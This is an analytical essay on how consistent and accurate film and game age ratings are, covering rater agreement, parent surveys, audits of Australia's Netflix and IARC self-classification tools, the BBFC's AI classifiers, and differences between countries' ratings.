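The majority pointed to real differences. The new film had prolonged close-ups, recognisable victims and far more blood, and the event was recent and Australian. But in 2025 the lack of editing or added effects had counted towards a lower rating, whereas in 2026 the majority decided that the lack of editing made the footage "raw and intrusive" and contributed to its very high impact. Each argument is reasonable by itself, but a company trying to predict the next decision would not know whether unedited footage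 helps or hurts its case.

The Review Board accepted that consistency has value but gave earlier decisions limited weight, because each work has its own content and context. For its day-to-day work, however, the Australian Classification Board keeps internal "Benchmarks" and "Board Standards". It says these are a record of practice and precedent, and that it reviews them every year. This difference may be one reason the two boards sometimes disagree. Appeals are a poor measure of how often they would disagree, because people don't pay for a review of a rating that everybody expects.

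### How often trained raters agree

To measure agreement properly, a board needs to give the same ordinary works to several raters who don't know each other's answers. The Dutch tests that Mulder and colleagues cited come closest to this. In those tests, 63% to 85% of coders matched the reference classification.

Those figures measure how often coders agree with a reference answer, and they agree with each other less often. If 63% of coders give the reference answer, two coders picked at random will both give it about 40% of the time (0.63 × 0.63). They could also agree on a wrong answer, which would add about 14 percentage points (0.37 × 0.37) if all the other coders made the same mistake. Two coders would therefore agree on that title between 40% and 53% of the time. In the best year, the same calculation gives 72% to 75%.

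Boards that use panels can reduce this problem, because a majority vote evens out some of the differences between individuals, but panels help much less with borderline films. The table shows what would happen if CARA drew five raters at random from a large pool of parents and they voted independently on whether a film should be PG-13 or R.

| Share of all parents who would choose R | Chance that a panel of five chooses R | Chance that two such panels disagree |
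|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 48% |
| 70% | 84% | 27% |
| 80% | 94% | 11% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 0.2% |

If 90 films out of 100 were like the bottom row and 10 like the top row, two panels would agree on about 95 of the 100, but on only about half of the ten borderline films. A board could therefore be very consistent overall even if its ratings of the films people argue about were close to random.

Real panels probably do better than this, since CARA trains its raters and they develop shared habits. Discussion also brings a panel's members closer to agreement, but a second panel might still reach a different rating. For example, one persuasive rater could lead a panel of five to a unanimous R that another five people would not have chosen.

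The disagreement in the table is *random*, meaning it has no consistent direction. Adding raters reduces its effect. If 70% of parents favour R, a panel of five gets the majority view wrong 16% of the time, and a panel of fifteen 5% of the time. *Systematic* disagreement has a direction, as when raters are consistently more lenient than parents or stricter with one kind of film. An alleged example is that Australian raters treat same-sex scenes as higher in impact. Adding raters with the same leaning does not reduce systematic disagreement.

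### How often parents agree with the ratings

Surveys commissioned by the boards usually find high approval. In November 2025, the research firm PSB Insights surveyed 1,502 American parents of children aged 5 to 16 for the Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026). Of these parents, 91% considered the ratings helpful and 83% considered them accurate, while 85% said that all the films they had seen in the past year had appropriate ratings.

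The other 15% objected to roughly one in five of the films they had seen. If these parents watched about as many films as everyone else, parents overall objected to only around 3% of ratings (0.15 × 0.20). Of the parents who objected, 72% thought a rating had been too soft and 12% too harsh, mostly because of violence, sex or language. Random errors would probably have produced a more even split, although parents may be quicker to notice a film that upsets their child than one that turns out milder than expected.

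The same parents were much less satisfied when PSB asked about specific content:

- Only 43% thought a film with the F-word could suitably be PG-13. CARA's rules allow one use as an expletive.
- In another question, 63% called gun violence inappropriate for a PG-13 film.
- CARA's rules allow brief nudity in a PG film. When parents rated invented films on a scale from 1 to 100, they placed one with brief nudity at 52 on average, in the middle of PG-13.

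These answers suggest that many parents want stricter rules than CARA applies, even though most call its ratings accurate. But the answers deserve some caution, for two reasons. Only 29% approved when a differently worded question asked how appropriate the F-word was for PG-13, so the wording alone moved the result by 14 points. Scores for the invented films also started high. Parents gave a film with no nudity, violence or strong language an average of 33, near the top of PG, though such a film might well be a G. PG-13 began at 37, so almost any addition was likely to push a film into it.

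The scores are also averages, so they don't show how much parents disagree. An average of 46 could mean that every parent chose PG-13, or that half chose PG and half chose R. CARA needs to know which, because in the second case there is no majority view for its raters to match.

Academic studies found similar problems in the middle of the scale. In *A Validity Test of Movie, Television, and Video-Game Ratings*, David Walsh and Douglas Gentile (2001) had parents assess films, programmes and games with a standard evaluation form. The parents agreed when the industry rated something unsuitable for children, but often disagreed when it rated something suitable, especially for teenagers. In *Parents' Evaluation of Media Ratings a Decade After the Television Ratings Were Introduced*, Gentile and colleagues (2011) found that parents disagreed with one another about the right ages for different kinds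 of content. If so, no single age label could satisfy them all.

Parents can still be content with the system even when they would have chosen different ratings. A mother who would have picked PG for a film may see nothing wrong with PG-13, and knowing the official rating before the film starts could influence her opinion. A survey about the past year also covers mostly ordinary films, which a board is unlikely to misrate.

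British surveys need the same care. The BBFC commissioned research into how people react to sexualised content in anime. *Nearly nine in ten say anime poses a child protection risk* (BBFC, 2025) reports that 88% saw a genuine risk to children if anime did not receive appropriate and consistent ratings, and concludes that the BBFC's approach was "strongly supported by the public". That is good evidence that people want ratings for anime, but someone could want ratings and still disagree with every one the BBFC has issued. It is more informative to show people particular works and ask what rating they would give, as the BBFC did with *The Suicide Squad*.

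Complaints are even less informative. Screen Daily reported that *Dune: Part Two* drew thirteen complaints about violence at 12A, some of them about knives, and that the BBFC defended the rating partly by pointing to the science-fiction setting. Thirteen is very few for such a popular film, but few unhappy parents are likely to complain. Boards sometimes change a rating themselves. In 2021 the BBFC raised the anime series *High School DxD BorN* from 15 to 18, and its distributor had to recall the discs, according to Osmond (2025), in *BBFC Reports On Age Ratings For Anime*.

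### What content advice leaves out

Raters can agree on an age rating and still leave out content that a parent wanted to know about. Kevin Haninger and Kimberly Thompson checked ESRB ratings for such omissions in *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games* (2004). They took a random sample of 81 games rated T for Teen, had someone play each for at least an hour, and compared the recorded content with the descriptors on the box.

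In 39 of the games, or 48%, they found content that could have justified a descriptor the ESRB had not assigned. Only seven games had a descriptor for content that did not turn up during the hour of play. Longer play could only have raised the first count and lowered the second, so the imbalance looks systematic.

The ESRB had not necessarily made a mistake in all 39 cases. Haninger and Thompson recorded whether content was present, while a board may leave out material that is too mild or rare to matter for the rating. If a T-rated game had one mild swear word and no descriptor for language, they would count an omission, even though leaving the descriptor out would be sensible by the board's standard. The study is stronger evidence that the descriptors were an incomplete guide to content than that the raters misapplied their criteria. It also covers games from more than twenty years ago.

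### Are independent films rated more strictly?

The most serious charge of systematic error against CARA is that it favours the studios that own the system. In *The Ratings Game*, Waguespack and Sorenson (2011) compared American films with similar content and found that those from the association's members received more lenient ratings than those from independent distributors. So did films whose producers and directors were more central in the industry.

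Their measure of content came from Kids-in-Mind, a website that scores films for parents. A film with a moderate score of 12 "might be twice as likely" to get an R if it was released by an independent distributor instead of a major studio, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2010). The difference could be worth a lot of money. Yale Alumni Magazine's *PG or Not PG* reported that PG-13 films earn 76% more than R films on average. The rating is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the two groups contain very different films.

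Sorenson suggested that raters might be star-struck or might feel pressure to please famous film-makers. CARA's rules make direct pressure difficult by keeping raters anonymous and independent of the studios. These protections do little to stop raters from being star-struck, because raters know whose film they are watching. CARA's chair told NBC Los Angeles that they sit through the credits.

The gap could also arise without favouritism. CARA's threshold rules benefit film-makers who know exactly where the limits are. A studio that has released hundreds of films knows to remove the second F-word, while a first-time director may not, and that one word makes little difference to a film's overall content score. Distributors may also submit several versions of a film before accepting a rating, which is easier for a company with the money and time to re-edit. Independent film-makers whose audience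 is adults may have no reason to make such cuts.

These explanations call for different remedies. If studios understand the rules better, CARA could help independents by publishing more detailed criteria and examples, as it has begun to do with its guide for parents. If famous names influence raters, clearer criteria would help less, and CARA would need to hide those names where it could. CARA could test for this influence by showing the same little-known films to two panels, with a studio logo and credits added for only one panel. A difference between the panels' first ballots would be hard to explain except by the name on the film.

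## How well do companies and software match the board?

Panels of raters now produce only a small share of age ratings. In Australia, companies and their software made more than 99% of classification decisions in 2024–25. In Britain, Netflix and Prime Video issue BBFC ratings for their own catalogues. Both are forms of self-rating, in which a company applies the board's criteria to the works it distributes and the board checks some of the results. Australia has published enough detail about its checks to show how often the board agrees with the self-ratings.

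### Who rates in the board's place

In October 2016 the Australian minister responsible for classification approved a pilot of the Netflix Classification Tool. The software turns data about what a film contains into a rating and content advice, according to Australian Classification's *Report on the Pilot of the Netflix Classification Tool* (2018). The result can be wrong because the data are wrong, for example if they list violence in a film that has none, or because the software's rules rate the violence too high or too low.

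International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) ratings for games are based on the developer's answers to a questionnaire. Each participating authority converts the answers by its own rules, so the same game can receive different ratings in Australia, Germany and Brazil. A small studio can fill in one form instead of applying to each board separately, but one false answer can make the rating wrong in every territory.

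Australia has since approved two more tools for films. One belongs to Spherex, a company that rates films for its clients, and the other to Amazon, which has used it for Prime Video since September 2024. By law, a tool's decision counts as a decision of the board, but the board can revoke it and substitute its own.

Australia also accredits individuals to classify films and games. They must complete training that the department developed with the board, and pass an exam. They may not classify anything likely to be refused classification or to fall into X 18+, the category for sexually explicit films. According to the Classification Board, the number of decisions they made rose from 162 to 2,958 in one year. More than half of the new total came from Warner Bros. Discovery, which used accredited classifiers for 1,603 titles when it launched HBO Max in Australia. The company also reused ratings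 that television broadcasters had already given. The board cannot revoke those ratings, and it must give an accredited classifier seven days to respond before it revokes a decision.

The British arrangements are contractual. Netflix staff apply the BBFC's guidelines in-house, and the board audits a proportion of their ratings each month under a deal that runs until at least late 2028, according to the BBFC. Prime Video adopted the same model in July 2025 after a twelve-month pilot, and the BBFC also trains Prime Video's staff. HBO Max is due to adopt it for future releases.

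In its announcements of these partnerships, the BBFC doesn't say how many titles it audits, how it selects them or how often it disagrees with the company. It does cite a survey in which 77% of parents said they have more confidence in Netflix's ratings because BBFC standards underpin them. That figure measures trust and is weak evidence that the ratings match the BBFC's, since parents who trust a rating have little reason to check it.

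### One sample, four percentages

The best evidence on accuracy comes from a check of the decisions Netflix's tool made in 2018. The responsible government department drew 68 of the 2,027 decisions at random and dropped two because the board had already rated those titles. Board members then watched the remaining 66 and chose their own ratings and content advice.

Australian Classification's *Monitoring program for the Netflix Classification Tool 2018–19* (2019) lists the results title by title, which makes it possible to set the two sets of ratings against each other:

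| | Board: G | Board: PG | Board: M | Board: MA 15+ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool: G** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Tool: PG** | 4 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| **Tool: M** | 0 | 6 | 30 | 3 | 39 |
| **Tool: MA 15+** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| **Total** | 6 | 17 | 34 | 9 | 66 |

The tool and the board chose the same rating for 49 titles, the tool was higher for 13 and lower for 4, and they never differed by more than one category. Four quite different percentages come out of this one sample:

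| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 49 of 66 | 74% |
| Same rating or one higher | 49 + 13 = 62 of 66 | 94% |
| "Broadly consistent" | 62 − 3 = 59 of 66 | 89% |
| Revoked by the board | 13 + 4 + 36 = 53 of 66 | 80% |

The department and Netflix had agreed beforehand on what "broadly consistent" meant. The tool's rating had to be the same as the board's, or one category higher in a borderline case, and its content advice had to name something that was in the film. Three titles failed only because of the advice, which wrongly listed violence in two films and drug references in a children's series, *Free Rein*.

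The 80% is so high because the board also revoked 36 decisions that had the right rating but different content advice. Many of the differences were trivial. For *Chilling Adventures of Sabrina*, which the board checked separately after a complaint, the tool's advice was "Strong Horror Themes Strong Blood and Gore Strong Violence", and the board changed it to "Strong horror themes and violence". At the time, the board normally mentioned blood and gore only when they were the overwhelming type of violence in a film.

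The board wasn't consistent about these changes either. The tool gave both *Papa the Great* and *Dukhtar* an M for "Violence Mature Themes". The board preferred "Mature themes and violence" for both films, but it revoked the decision on *Dukhtar* and not the one on *Papa the Great*. The revocation rate therefore partly reflects how strict the board was about wording in each case.

Some of the differences mattered to viewers. The tool's advice for the musical *Been So Long* mentioned sex scenes and coarse language, and the board added sexual references and drug use. The decision still counted as broadly consistent, because the definition penalised advice about content that was absent but not the omission of content that was present. The same definition would have missed most of the problems Haninger and Thompson found in game descriptors. In other cases the tool's advice gave parents more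 information than the board's. Its advice for *Martyrs of Marriage* included "Suicide Themes", which the board replaced with "Mature themes and coarse language".

The best of the four figures to use depends on the question. A parent who relies on the age label cares mostly about the ratings, so 74% and the direction of the errors are more useful than 89% or 80%. Exact agreement needs a correction for chance, because the tool and the board both rated over half of the titles M. Two raters assigning ratings at random in the proportions given by the table's totals would agree on 39% of titles. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or about 0.58, which means the tool was a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

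The table also shows that the tool gave an M to three of the nine titles the board rated MA 15+, the lowest category with a legal restriction, a weakness hidden by the 94% figure. The tool's advice mentioned violence in all three cases, but it rated the violence moderate where the board rated it strong. That distinction is also the hardest judgement in the restaurant scene. Nine titles are far too few for a reliable rate, but errors matter most for these titles.

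The tool's 74% is hard to judge without knowing how often two panels from the board would agree with each other. Australia has not reported such a test alongside these checks. The figure falls within the range that trained Dutch coders achieved, although their tests used a different system.

### Why a low rating always counted as an error

The department tolerated some ratings that were too high but none that were too low, reasoning that a low rating "would not provide adequate protection to consumers". An M film that turns out milder than expected does very little harm, but a parent who relies on a PG rating that is too low may let a child watch something upsetting.

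Australian Classification defined a borderline case as one where the arguments for the higher and lower categories are equally valid. Under that definition, a tool's choice of the lower category is as reasonable as a choice of the higher one. The department rejected the lower choice anyway because of the possible consequences. This is a defensible judgment about which mistakes are worse, but it doesn't follow from the definition of a borderline film.

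Ratings that are too high also cause problems. If a family restricts a child's profile to G, the child can't watch a nature series that the tool has wrongly rated PG. If many mild programmes carry an M, parents may start to ignore that rating. Counting "same or one higher" as a match also rewards excessive caution, since a tool that rated every film exactly one category too high would score 100% on that measure and 0% for exact agreement.

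The borderline condition should have prevented this, but the department seems to have applied it generously. It counted 12 of the 13 high ratings as broadly consistent, and the thirteenth failed because of its content advice. Two of the 12 were nature programmes, one of them *David Attenborough's Natural Curiosities*, which the tool rated PG for "Predatory Animal Behaviour". The board rated both G with the advice "General", which it uses when nothing in a film needs a specific warning. A programme like that seems unlikely to be on the border of PG.

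The effect shows up when the 2018 sample is set beside the pilot's final test, a random sample of 127 decisions from late 2017:

| | Late 2017 (127 titles) | 2018 (66 titles) |
|---|---|---|
| Same rating | 92% | 74% |
| Tool higher | 4% | 20% |
| Tool lower | 4% | 6% |
| "Broadly consistent" | 93% | 89% |

The department noted that broad consistency had fallen from 93% to 89% and suggested that the smaller sample might be the reason. But exact agreement fell by 18 percentage points, and a drop that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Broad consistency fell much less because most of the new disagreements were ratings higher than the board's, which still counted as consistent.

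The tool may have become more cautious, perhaps because Netflix adjusted it to avoid the only kind of rating error that always counted against it. The checking method also changed. In the pilot, trained department staff watched each film and made a recommendation, and the board then decided whether it agreed with the tool. In the 2018 check, the board's members watched every title themselves. If they were more lenient than the staff, the tool may not have changed at all.

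Ratings that were too low were rare in both samples. If 6% of all 2,027 decisions in 2018 were too low, about 120 titles were affected, but the sample contained only four such cases, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 300. Viewers reported almost none of them. The authorities received only two complaints about the tool's decisions between October 2018 and June 2019, one of them about *Sabrina*, whose rating the board confirmed.

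### Why 83% is not an error rate

The board's more recent figures look alarming at first. In 2024–25 it and its delegates, department staff whom the board has trained, revoked 83% of the IARC decisions they checked. The figures for each source of ratings, from the Classification Board, are as follows:

| Source | Decisions | Thorough checks | Rating changed | Only advice changed | Share of checks ending in revocation |
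|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARC | 394,619 | 4,621 | 2,192 | 1,649 | 83% |
| Netflix | 2,237 | 46 | 10 | 22 | 70% |
| Spherex | 1,110 | 19 | 4 | 7 | 58% |
| Amazon | 3,907 | 22 | 5 | 2 | 32% |
| Accredited classifiers | 2,958 | 79 | 27 | 22 | 62% |

Australian Classification has since published an annual report for 2025–26, so these are not the newest figures.

The staff choose which games to check by looking for particular risks, such as first-person shooters, blood and gore, and simulated gambling. These games are probably more likely than most to be rated wrongly, so the 83% is not an estimate of how many IARC ratings are wrong overall.

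The 3,841 revoked decisions were just under 1% of all IARC decisions that year. The overall error rate depends almost entirely on the roughly 390,000 games that nobody checked. The board would have found the same 83% whether 1% or 20% of those games had the wrong rating or advice, but the overall error rate would be about 2% in the first case and about 21% in the second.

A random sample of about 400 games would be enough to estimate the error rate to within five percentage points, and the staff already check more than ten times that number. The board says that targeted checks lead to more changes than random ones, but its report gives no separate figure for random checks. Both are useful, since targeted checks correct more bad ratings per hour and random checks show how many remain. The same distinction will matter for anyone auditing an AI content policy.

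The Netflix checks show how much the choice of titles can affect the results. In the first phase of the pilot, when staff chose three-quarters of the titles deliberately, the board changed the rating of 33 titles out of 119, or 28%. In the random sample that followed, it changed 10 out of 127, or 8%. Netflix had improved the tool in between, so selection doesn't explain the whole difference. In the 2018 check, the board also looked at 11 titles it had picked because of complaints, press coverage or its own concerns. It revoked all 11 decisions, and two of the ratings were too low. The tool had rated one of those two, *White Girl*, MA 15+ with seven warnings, and the board raised it to R 18+.

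For the same reason, the table can't be used to rank the companies. The board thoroughly checks a film when a general look, a complaint or a news story suggests a problem, so a company with a few conspicuous mistakes could look worse than one with many that nobody noticed. The board changed the rating itself in almost the same share of checks for all three film tools (22% for Netflix, 21% for Spherex and 23% for Amazon). Nearly all of the gap between Amazon's 32% and Netflix's 70% comes from content advice.

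The board lowered eight of Netflix's ratings and raised two, so the tool still seems to lean towards caution, as it did in 2018. Among the IARC decisions, the board and its delegates raised 1,892 ratings and lowered 300. Developers may understate what their games contain, either to reach a wider audience or because they misunderstand the questions. But the checks concentrate on the kinds of game where a low rating is most likely, which would produce a similar pattern even if developers were honest and careful.

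The figures for accredited classifiers come closest to a true error rate, because the board gave all 2,958 of their decisions at least a general check. It revoked 49 of them, or 1.7%. That is a minimum, since a general check probably misses errors that would be obvious to someone who watched the whole film.

The Classification Board thoroughly checks few films because it has few members. It had the equivalent of 4.6 full-time members in 2024–25, down from 6.7 five years earlier, and it thoroughly checked 87 of the 7,254 decisions that the three film tools made. Its plan for 2026–27 mentions "inconsistent industry self-classification" and includes monitoring the accuracy of all four tools and the accredited classifiers.

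Software has a clear advantage over people in applying a new rule everywhere at once. Australia's mandatory ratings for gambling in games began on 22 September 2024. IARC's R 18+ decisions rose from 1,944 in the previous year to 7,501, and its M decisions rose by a third. The new rules for simulated gambling and paid loot boxes are the obvious explanation, though the board does not analyse the increase. A panel would have needed years to rate that many games. The ratings still depend on developers disclosing gambling in their games, which is presumably why the staff keep checking for it.

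### The BBFC's AI tool

The AI tool that the BBFC used for HBO Max's British launch recorded each title's content issues, and compliance officers used that record to choose the rating and write the content advice. Roseveare (2026) reported in *BBFC deploys AI tool to classify HBO Max library* that this was the first time the BBFC had developed and used such a tool for its own classification work.

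When a person makes the final decision, false alarms are easier to catch than missed content. If the software mistook red paint for blood, an officer who looked at the scene would quickly see the mistake. A stabbing that the software failed to flag is more dangerous, because nothing would direct the officer to it. An officer who watched every episode in full would still notice it, but then the tool would save much less time. The BBFC's announcement doesn't specify how much of each title the officers watched, which is essential to judging the process.

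The claimed saving, six months against 1,570 officer working days, is also difficult to assess because the BBFC has not said how many officer days the work took with the tool. Six months contain about 125 working days, so twelve or thirteen officers working full time could have finished in the same period without AI.

The BBFC tested the tool against its nine content issues "to ensure its reliability" before using it, according to Broadcast, but neither that report nor the board's announcement gives the results. The only accuracy figure the BBFC has given is for an earlier prototype, which it built with Amazon Web Services in 2023. The BBFC reported that the prototype achieved "80% accuracy when identifying content issues" in early testing, with potential time savings of 60%.

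The 80% figure could mean several things. If the prototype found 80% of the scenes with a relevant issue, it missed one in five. If 80% of its flags were correct, the number of scenes it missed is unknown. If it labelled 80% of all scenes correctly, a tool that flagged nothing might have scored higher, since most scenes may contain no issue. The BBFC also gave no breakdown by issue, though a swear word is probably much easier to recognise than a threatening tone.

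A film's rating often depends on its strongest scene. If the first reading is right and the misses are random, the tool would overlook that scene in about one film in five. The real figure could be lower if strong scenes are easier to detect, or higher if the decisive scene is disturbing because of its context rather than anything visible. The tool used for HBO Max may also be much better than a 2023 prototype, because AI has improved quickly since then.

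A fair test would compare the tool's flags with those of officers who had watched the same titles in full without seeing its results. For each content issue, the BBFC could publish how many scenes the tool missed and how many it flagged wrongly. It could also publish how often officers reached a different rating when they worked from the tool's record. The board already has suitable material, since its officers have been tagging issues by hand for years. IBC reported that the BBFC does not train the tool on the content it analyses, a promise meant to protect studios' rights. The comparison would not break that promise.

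The board plans to sell this kind of software. In October 2025 it began a project to turn an AI scanner called Mira from a proof of concept into a product that customers can use online. The project received a British government grant of £988,856 and was due to finish by 30 September 2026. Mira records the timing and severity of each issue in a form that does not depend on any one country's rules, and the BBFC intends it for everything from films to social media videos. When the BBFC announced the grant, it said Mira would reduce human error and bias by "spotting details the human eye could miss", but it gave no accuracy figures.

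If Mira is used for social media, the officers will find it harder to keep the final say. A few officers can review flagged scenes from one streaming catalogue, but not from millions of short videos, so the software's error rate would matter far more than it did for HBO Max.

The BBFC has also piloted a tool called CLEARD, which generates age ratings for different countries. A single record of a film's contents could supply ratings for all of them, much as IARC's questionnaire does for games. A mistake in the record could then affect the ratings in every country, and even a perfect record would be useful only if each country's rules for interpreting it were right.

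## Why do countries rate the same film differently?

Rating boards in four English-speaking countries each gave a different rating to *Oppenheimer* (2023), Christopher Nolan's drama about the physicist who led the building of the atomic bomb, though they cited much the same reasons.

| Country | Rating | Effect in cinemas | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | M | Advice only | Sex scenes, offensive language, nudity, suicide |
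| Australia | MA 15+ | Under-15s need an adult | Strong sex and a suicide scene |
| United States | R | Under-17s need a parent or guardian | Some sexuality, nudity and language |
| Britain | 15 | Nobody under 15 | Strong language, sex |

A fourteen-year-old could see *Oppenheimer* alone in New Zealand and with a parent in Australia or the United States, but not at all in a British cinema. All four boards mentioned sex in their reasons, and none mentioned violence, which the Australian entry rates as having "very mild impact" (Classification Office, *And the rating is*, 2024; Australian Classification, *Oppenheimer*; BBFC, *Oppenheimer*; and, for the American wording, Epicstream, *Why Is Oppenheimer Rated R?*).

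New Zealand can also be strict. It restricted *Poor Things* (2023), a dark comedy about a woman's sexual awakening, to adults, as did Britain. Australia rated it MA 15+, the same as *Oppenheimer*, according to Australian Classification's *Poor Things* entry. The Government of Alberta, in Canada, rated it 18A, which admits younger viewers with an adult. The British version was also slightly different. According to Film Stories' *Poor Things cut*, the BBFC told Disney that even an 18 rating would require changes to a short sequence of sexual activity in the presence of children, because of a 1978 child-protection law.

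Apart from such cuts, ratings can differ because boards use different age categories, give different weight to sex, violence and swearing, or are required by law to answer different questions. Comparing the ratings alone does not show why they differ.

### How much of the difference comes from the scale?

*The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age-based ratings* (Leenders and Eliashberg, 2011) covers mainly Hollywood films shown in nine countries between April 1996 and the end of 2000. It converts each rating into the minimum recommended age for watching without a parent, then compares each country's ratings with the American ratings of the same films.

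| Country | Films | Average age there | Average age in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 156 | 13.1 | 13.9 |
| Britain | 135 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| Germany | 136 | 10.8 | 13.9 |
| Sweden | 107 | 10.6 | 14.2 |
| Hong Kong | 73 | 10.4 | 14.6 |
| Spain | 122 | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| Italy | 26 | 2.7 | 14.5 |
| France | 93 | 1.6 | 14.0 |

The differences remained when they kept only films with identical running times, so local cuts do not explain them. But the paper's other figures for France and Italy don't fit these averages. It reports that only 19% of the Italian sample was open to all ages. Since Italy's lowest restriction was 14, its average would have to be above 11. The French leniency does appear in newer data. Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei (2026) collected ratings from ten countries for *CineSubBench*, a test of how well language models understand films. France's most common label, "Tous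 publics" (all audiences), covered 72% of the films they evaluated, while the most common American label was R, at 49%.

Converting ratings into ages also makes the English-speaking countries look stricter than they are. Leenders and Eliashberg counted Australia's M as 15 and America's PG-13 as 13, although neither rating keeps anyone out. By their measure, *My Best Friend's Wedding* was a 15 in Australia, a 13 in the United States and open to all in Sweden, but a ten-year-old could legally have seen it alone in all three countries. Continental labels can also be less strict than they look. In Germany, children aged six and over can see a 12-rated film with a parent or, since 2021, with another adult whom the parents have put in charge, according to *Novellierung Jugendschutzgesetz* (2021) by the FSK, the German film industry's rating body.

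Countries would label a film differently even if their raters agreed about it, because their age categories differ. Suppose raters everywhere thought a film suitable from the age of 13. The United States has a category for that age, but British raters must choose between 12 and 15, Swedish raters between 11 and 15, and German raters between 12 and 16. If those three countries rounded up, the film would be rated 15 in Britain and Sweden and 16 in Germany. Belgium had only one age limit in 2015, at 16, according to answers from national authorities published by FSF, German television's self-regulation body. Its raters would have had to choose between 16 and no limit.

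France rates films separately for cinema and television, so national culture cannot explain differences between the two ratings. A report by the French broadcasting regulator, summarised by the European Audiovisual Observatory, found that 34% of films passed for all audiences in cinemas carried a higher rating on television. Nearly all of these (32% of the total) were rated "not suitable for under-10s", a category that French cinemas do not have. The extra category probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it, since 17% of films rated 12 in cinemas rose to 16 on television, and cinemas also have a 16 rating. Broadcasters may be stricter because children can watch television without going through a box office.

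### Is America stricter on sex and Europe on violence?

The best-known claim about national differences is that American raters worry about sex and European raters about violence. Price, Palsson and Gentile tested this in 2014 with more than 1,000 films. Using measures of sex, violence and profanity from Kids-in-Mind and a similar American service, Screen It, they estimated how much each kind of content counted towards a mature rating in different countries. Among English-speaking countries, the United States gave the most weight to profanity and the least to violence. Across all the countries, the United States and Asian countries gave the most weight to sex, while Scandinavian countries gave the least to sex and the most to violence.

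A larger comparison gives a similar picture of Scandinavia but a less clear-cut one of Europe. In *Which countries care most about sex in movies?*, the film researcher Stephen Follows analysed 5,918 films released between 2000 and 2023, using ratings from 44 countries. He calculated the correlation between each country's ratings and the amount of sex in the films, where 1 means the two rise together perfectly and 0 means no relationship. He did the same for violence in *Which countries care most about violence in movies* and for bad language in *Which countries are most offended by swearing in films?*. A dash in the table marks a figure he doesn't give in his text.

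| Country | Sex | Violence | Swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.44 | – | 0.67 |
| Britain | 0.44 | 0.50 | – |
| Ireland | 0.53 | – | 0.66 |
| France | 0.28 | – | 0.37 |
| Italy | – | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Denmark | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Sweden | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Singapore | 0.56 | 0.37 | – |

Sweden and Denmark fit the claim very well. Britain and Ireland don't, since British ratings follow sexual content exactly as closely as American ratings do, and Irish ratings follow it more closely. Italy ranks close to the bottom for violence. The United States isn't exceptional on sex either, since ratings in Japan (0.59), Singapore and Canada (0.52) all follow sexual content more closely. It stands out much more for swearing, where it ties with South Africa for first place.

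These correlations don't measure strictness, although Follows describes them as showing which countries "care most". If one country moved every film with a lot of sex from PG to 12 and another moved the same films from PG to 18, the correlation would be equally high in both. A country that uses one label for most films, as France does, will tend to have low correlations for everything. France's correlations are low for sex and swearing, and in *Which nations rate drug content in movies most harshly*, Follows reports a low one for drugs too. The swearing correlations have a further problem because Follows measured swearing in the English versions, while French and Italian audiences often hear a dubbed one.

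European countries don't agree on how to rate individual films. Gledoskop's *International comparison* (2016), on a Slovenian rating website, lists twelve films with their ratings in several countries. Its columns have no headings, but the rating labels and the order of the key identify the countries.

| Film | Britain | Germany | Austria | Denmark | Sweden | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
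| *Sex Tape* | 15 | 12 | 14 | 7 | 7 | All |
| *The Expendables 3* | 12A | 16 | 16 | 11 | 15 | All |
| *Lucy* | 15 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 15 | All |

Broadly, Nordic boards are relaxed about sex and strict about violence, while American raters are unusually strict about swearing and put relatively little weight on violence. Britain was much stricter than Sweden on *Sex Tape*, a comedy about a couple whose home video gets out, and more lenient on *The Expendables 3*, a film full of gunfights. This pattern does not hold across Europe. Germany was more lenient than Britain on *Lucy*, another violent action film, and France passed all three for everyone, as it did nine of the twelve films on the list.

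The American pattern may come as much from the wording of the rules as from public opinion. In an older YouGov poll, most Americans thought sex or violence warranted an R, while fewer supported restricting films for bad language. But CARA's fixed limits on expletives will tie ratings closely to swearing whether or not parents care about swearing most.

### Harmful to a child, or unacceptable to a parent?

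Under Swedish law, raters must consider whether a film could harm the wellbeing of children in the age group concerned. Because this test concerns only children, the highest Swedish rating is 15. German law has a similar aim. *Altersfreigaben in Deutschland*, a guide from the Bavarian schools platform mebis, explains that ratings should keep children from seeing films that could impair their development, and are not educational recommendations.

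*Die Alterseinstufungen der FSK*, another German guide, from Schule des Hörens und Sehens, says there can be no fixed list of criteria for a film's possible effects. Raters have to consider the youngest children in each age group, and vulnerable children as well as average ones. For the lowest category, they consider whether dark scenes, fast cutting or loud, threatening sounds could frighten small children, who experience films very directly.

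CARA's raters, by contrast, try to predict what most American parents would want. Suppose a film would give 5% of twelve-year-olds months of nightmares, but 90% of parents would accept it at that age. German raters would have a good reason to choose 16, while CARA's would have a strong reason to choose PG-13. Now suppose a gentle film contains four F-words that would harm nobody, but 70% of parents want an R. The American rating would then be the stricter one, though in both cases the boards could disagree without either misjudging the film.

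Many systems, including Australia's, combine the two questions. In *A guide to sex*, the BBFC says that 12,000 people took part in its latest consultation, but also warns that a sex scene could at worst be "harmful to a child's development". Other boards have little in writing. One respondent to a survey of classifiers published by FSF (2017) described "rough, informal guidelines" and a vote among raters who weigh many factors.

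The philosopher Joel Feinberg explained why harm and offence need separate treatment. *Harm to Others* (1984) defines harm as a setback to a person's interests that also wrongs them. *Offense to Others* (1985) defines offence as an unpleasant state, such as disgust, shame or anger, that someone wrongfully causes in another person. Feinberg's main example is a bus passenger who can escape a series of revolting or embarrassing fellow passengers only by giving up an important journey. The passenger may have a terrible half hour without any damage to their health, property or prospects.

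Feinberg thought the law could sometimes restrict offensive conduct, depending on how intense and lasting the offence was, how many people would feel it, how easily they could avoid it and whether they had accepted the risk. An adult who reads "strong sex" on a poster and buys a ticket therefore has almost no grounds to complain of being offended. A warning does little to protect a nine-year-old who badly wants to see a horror film and then cannot sleep for a month.

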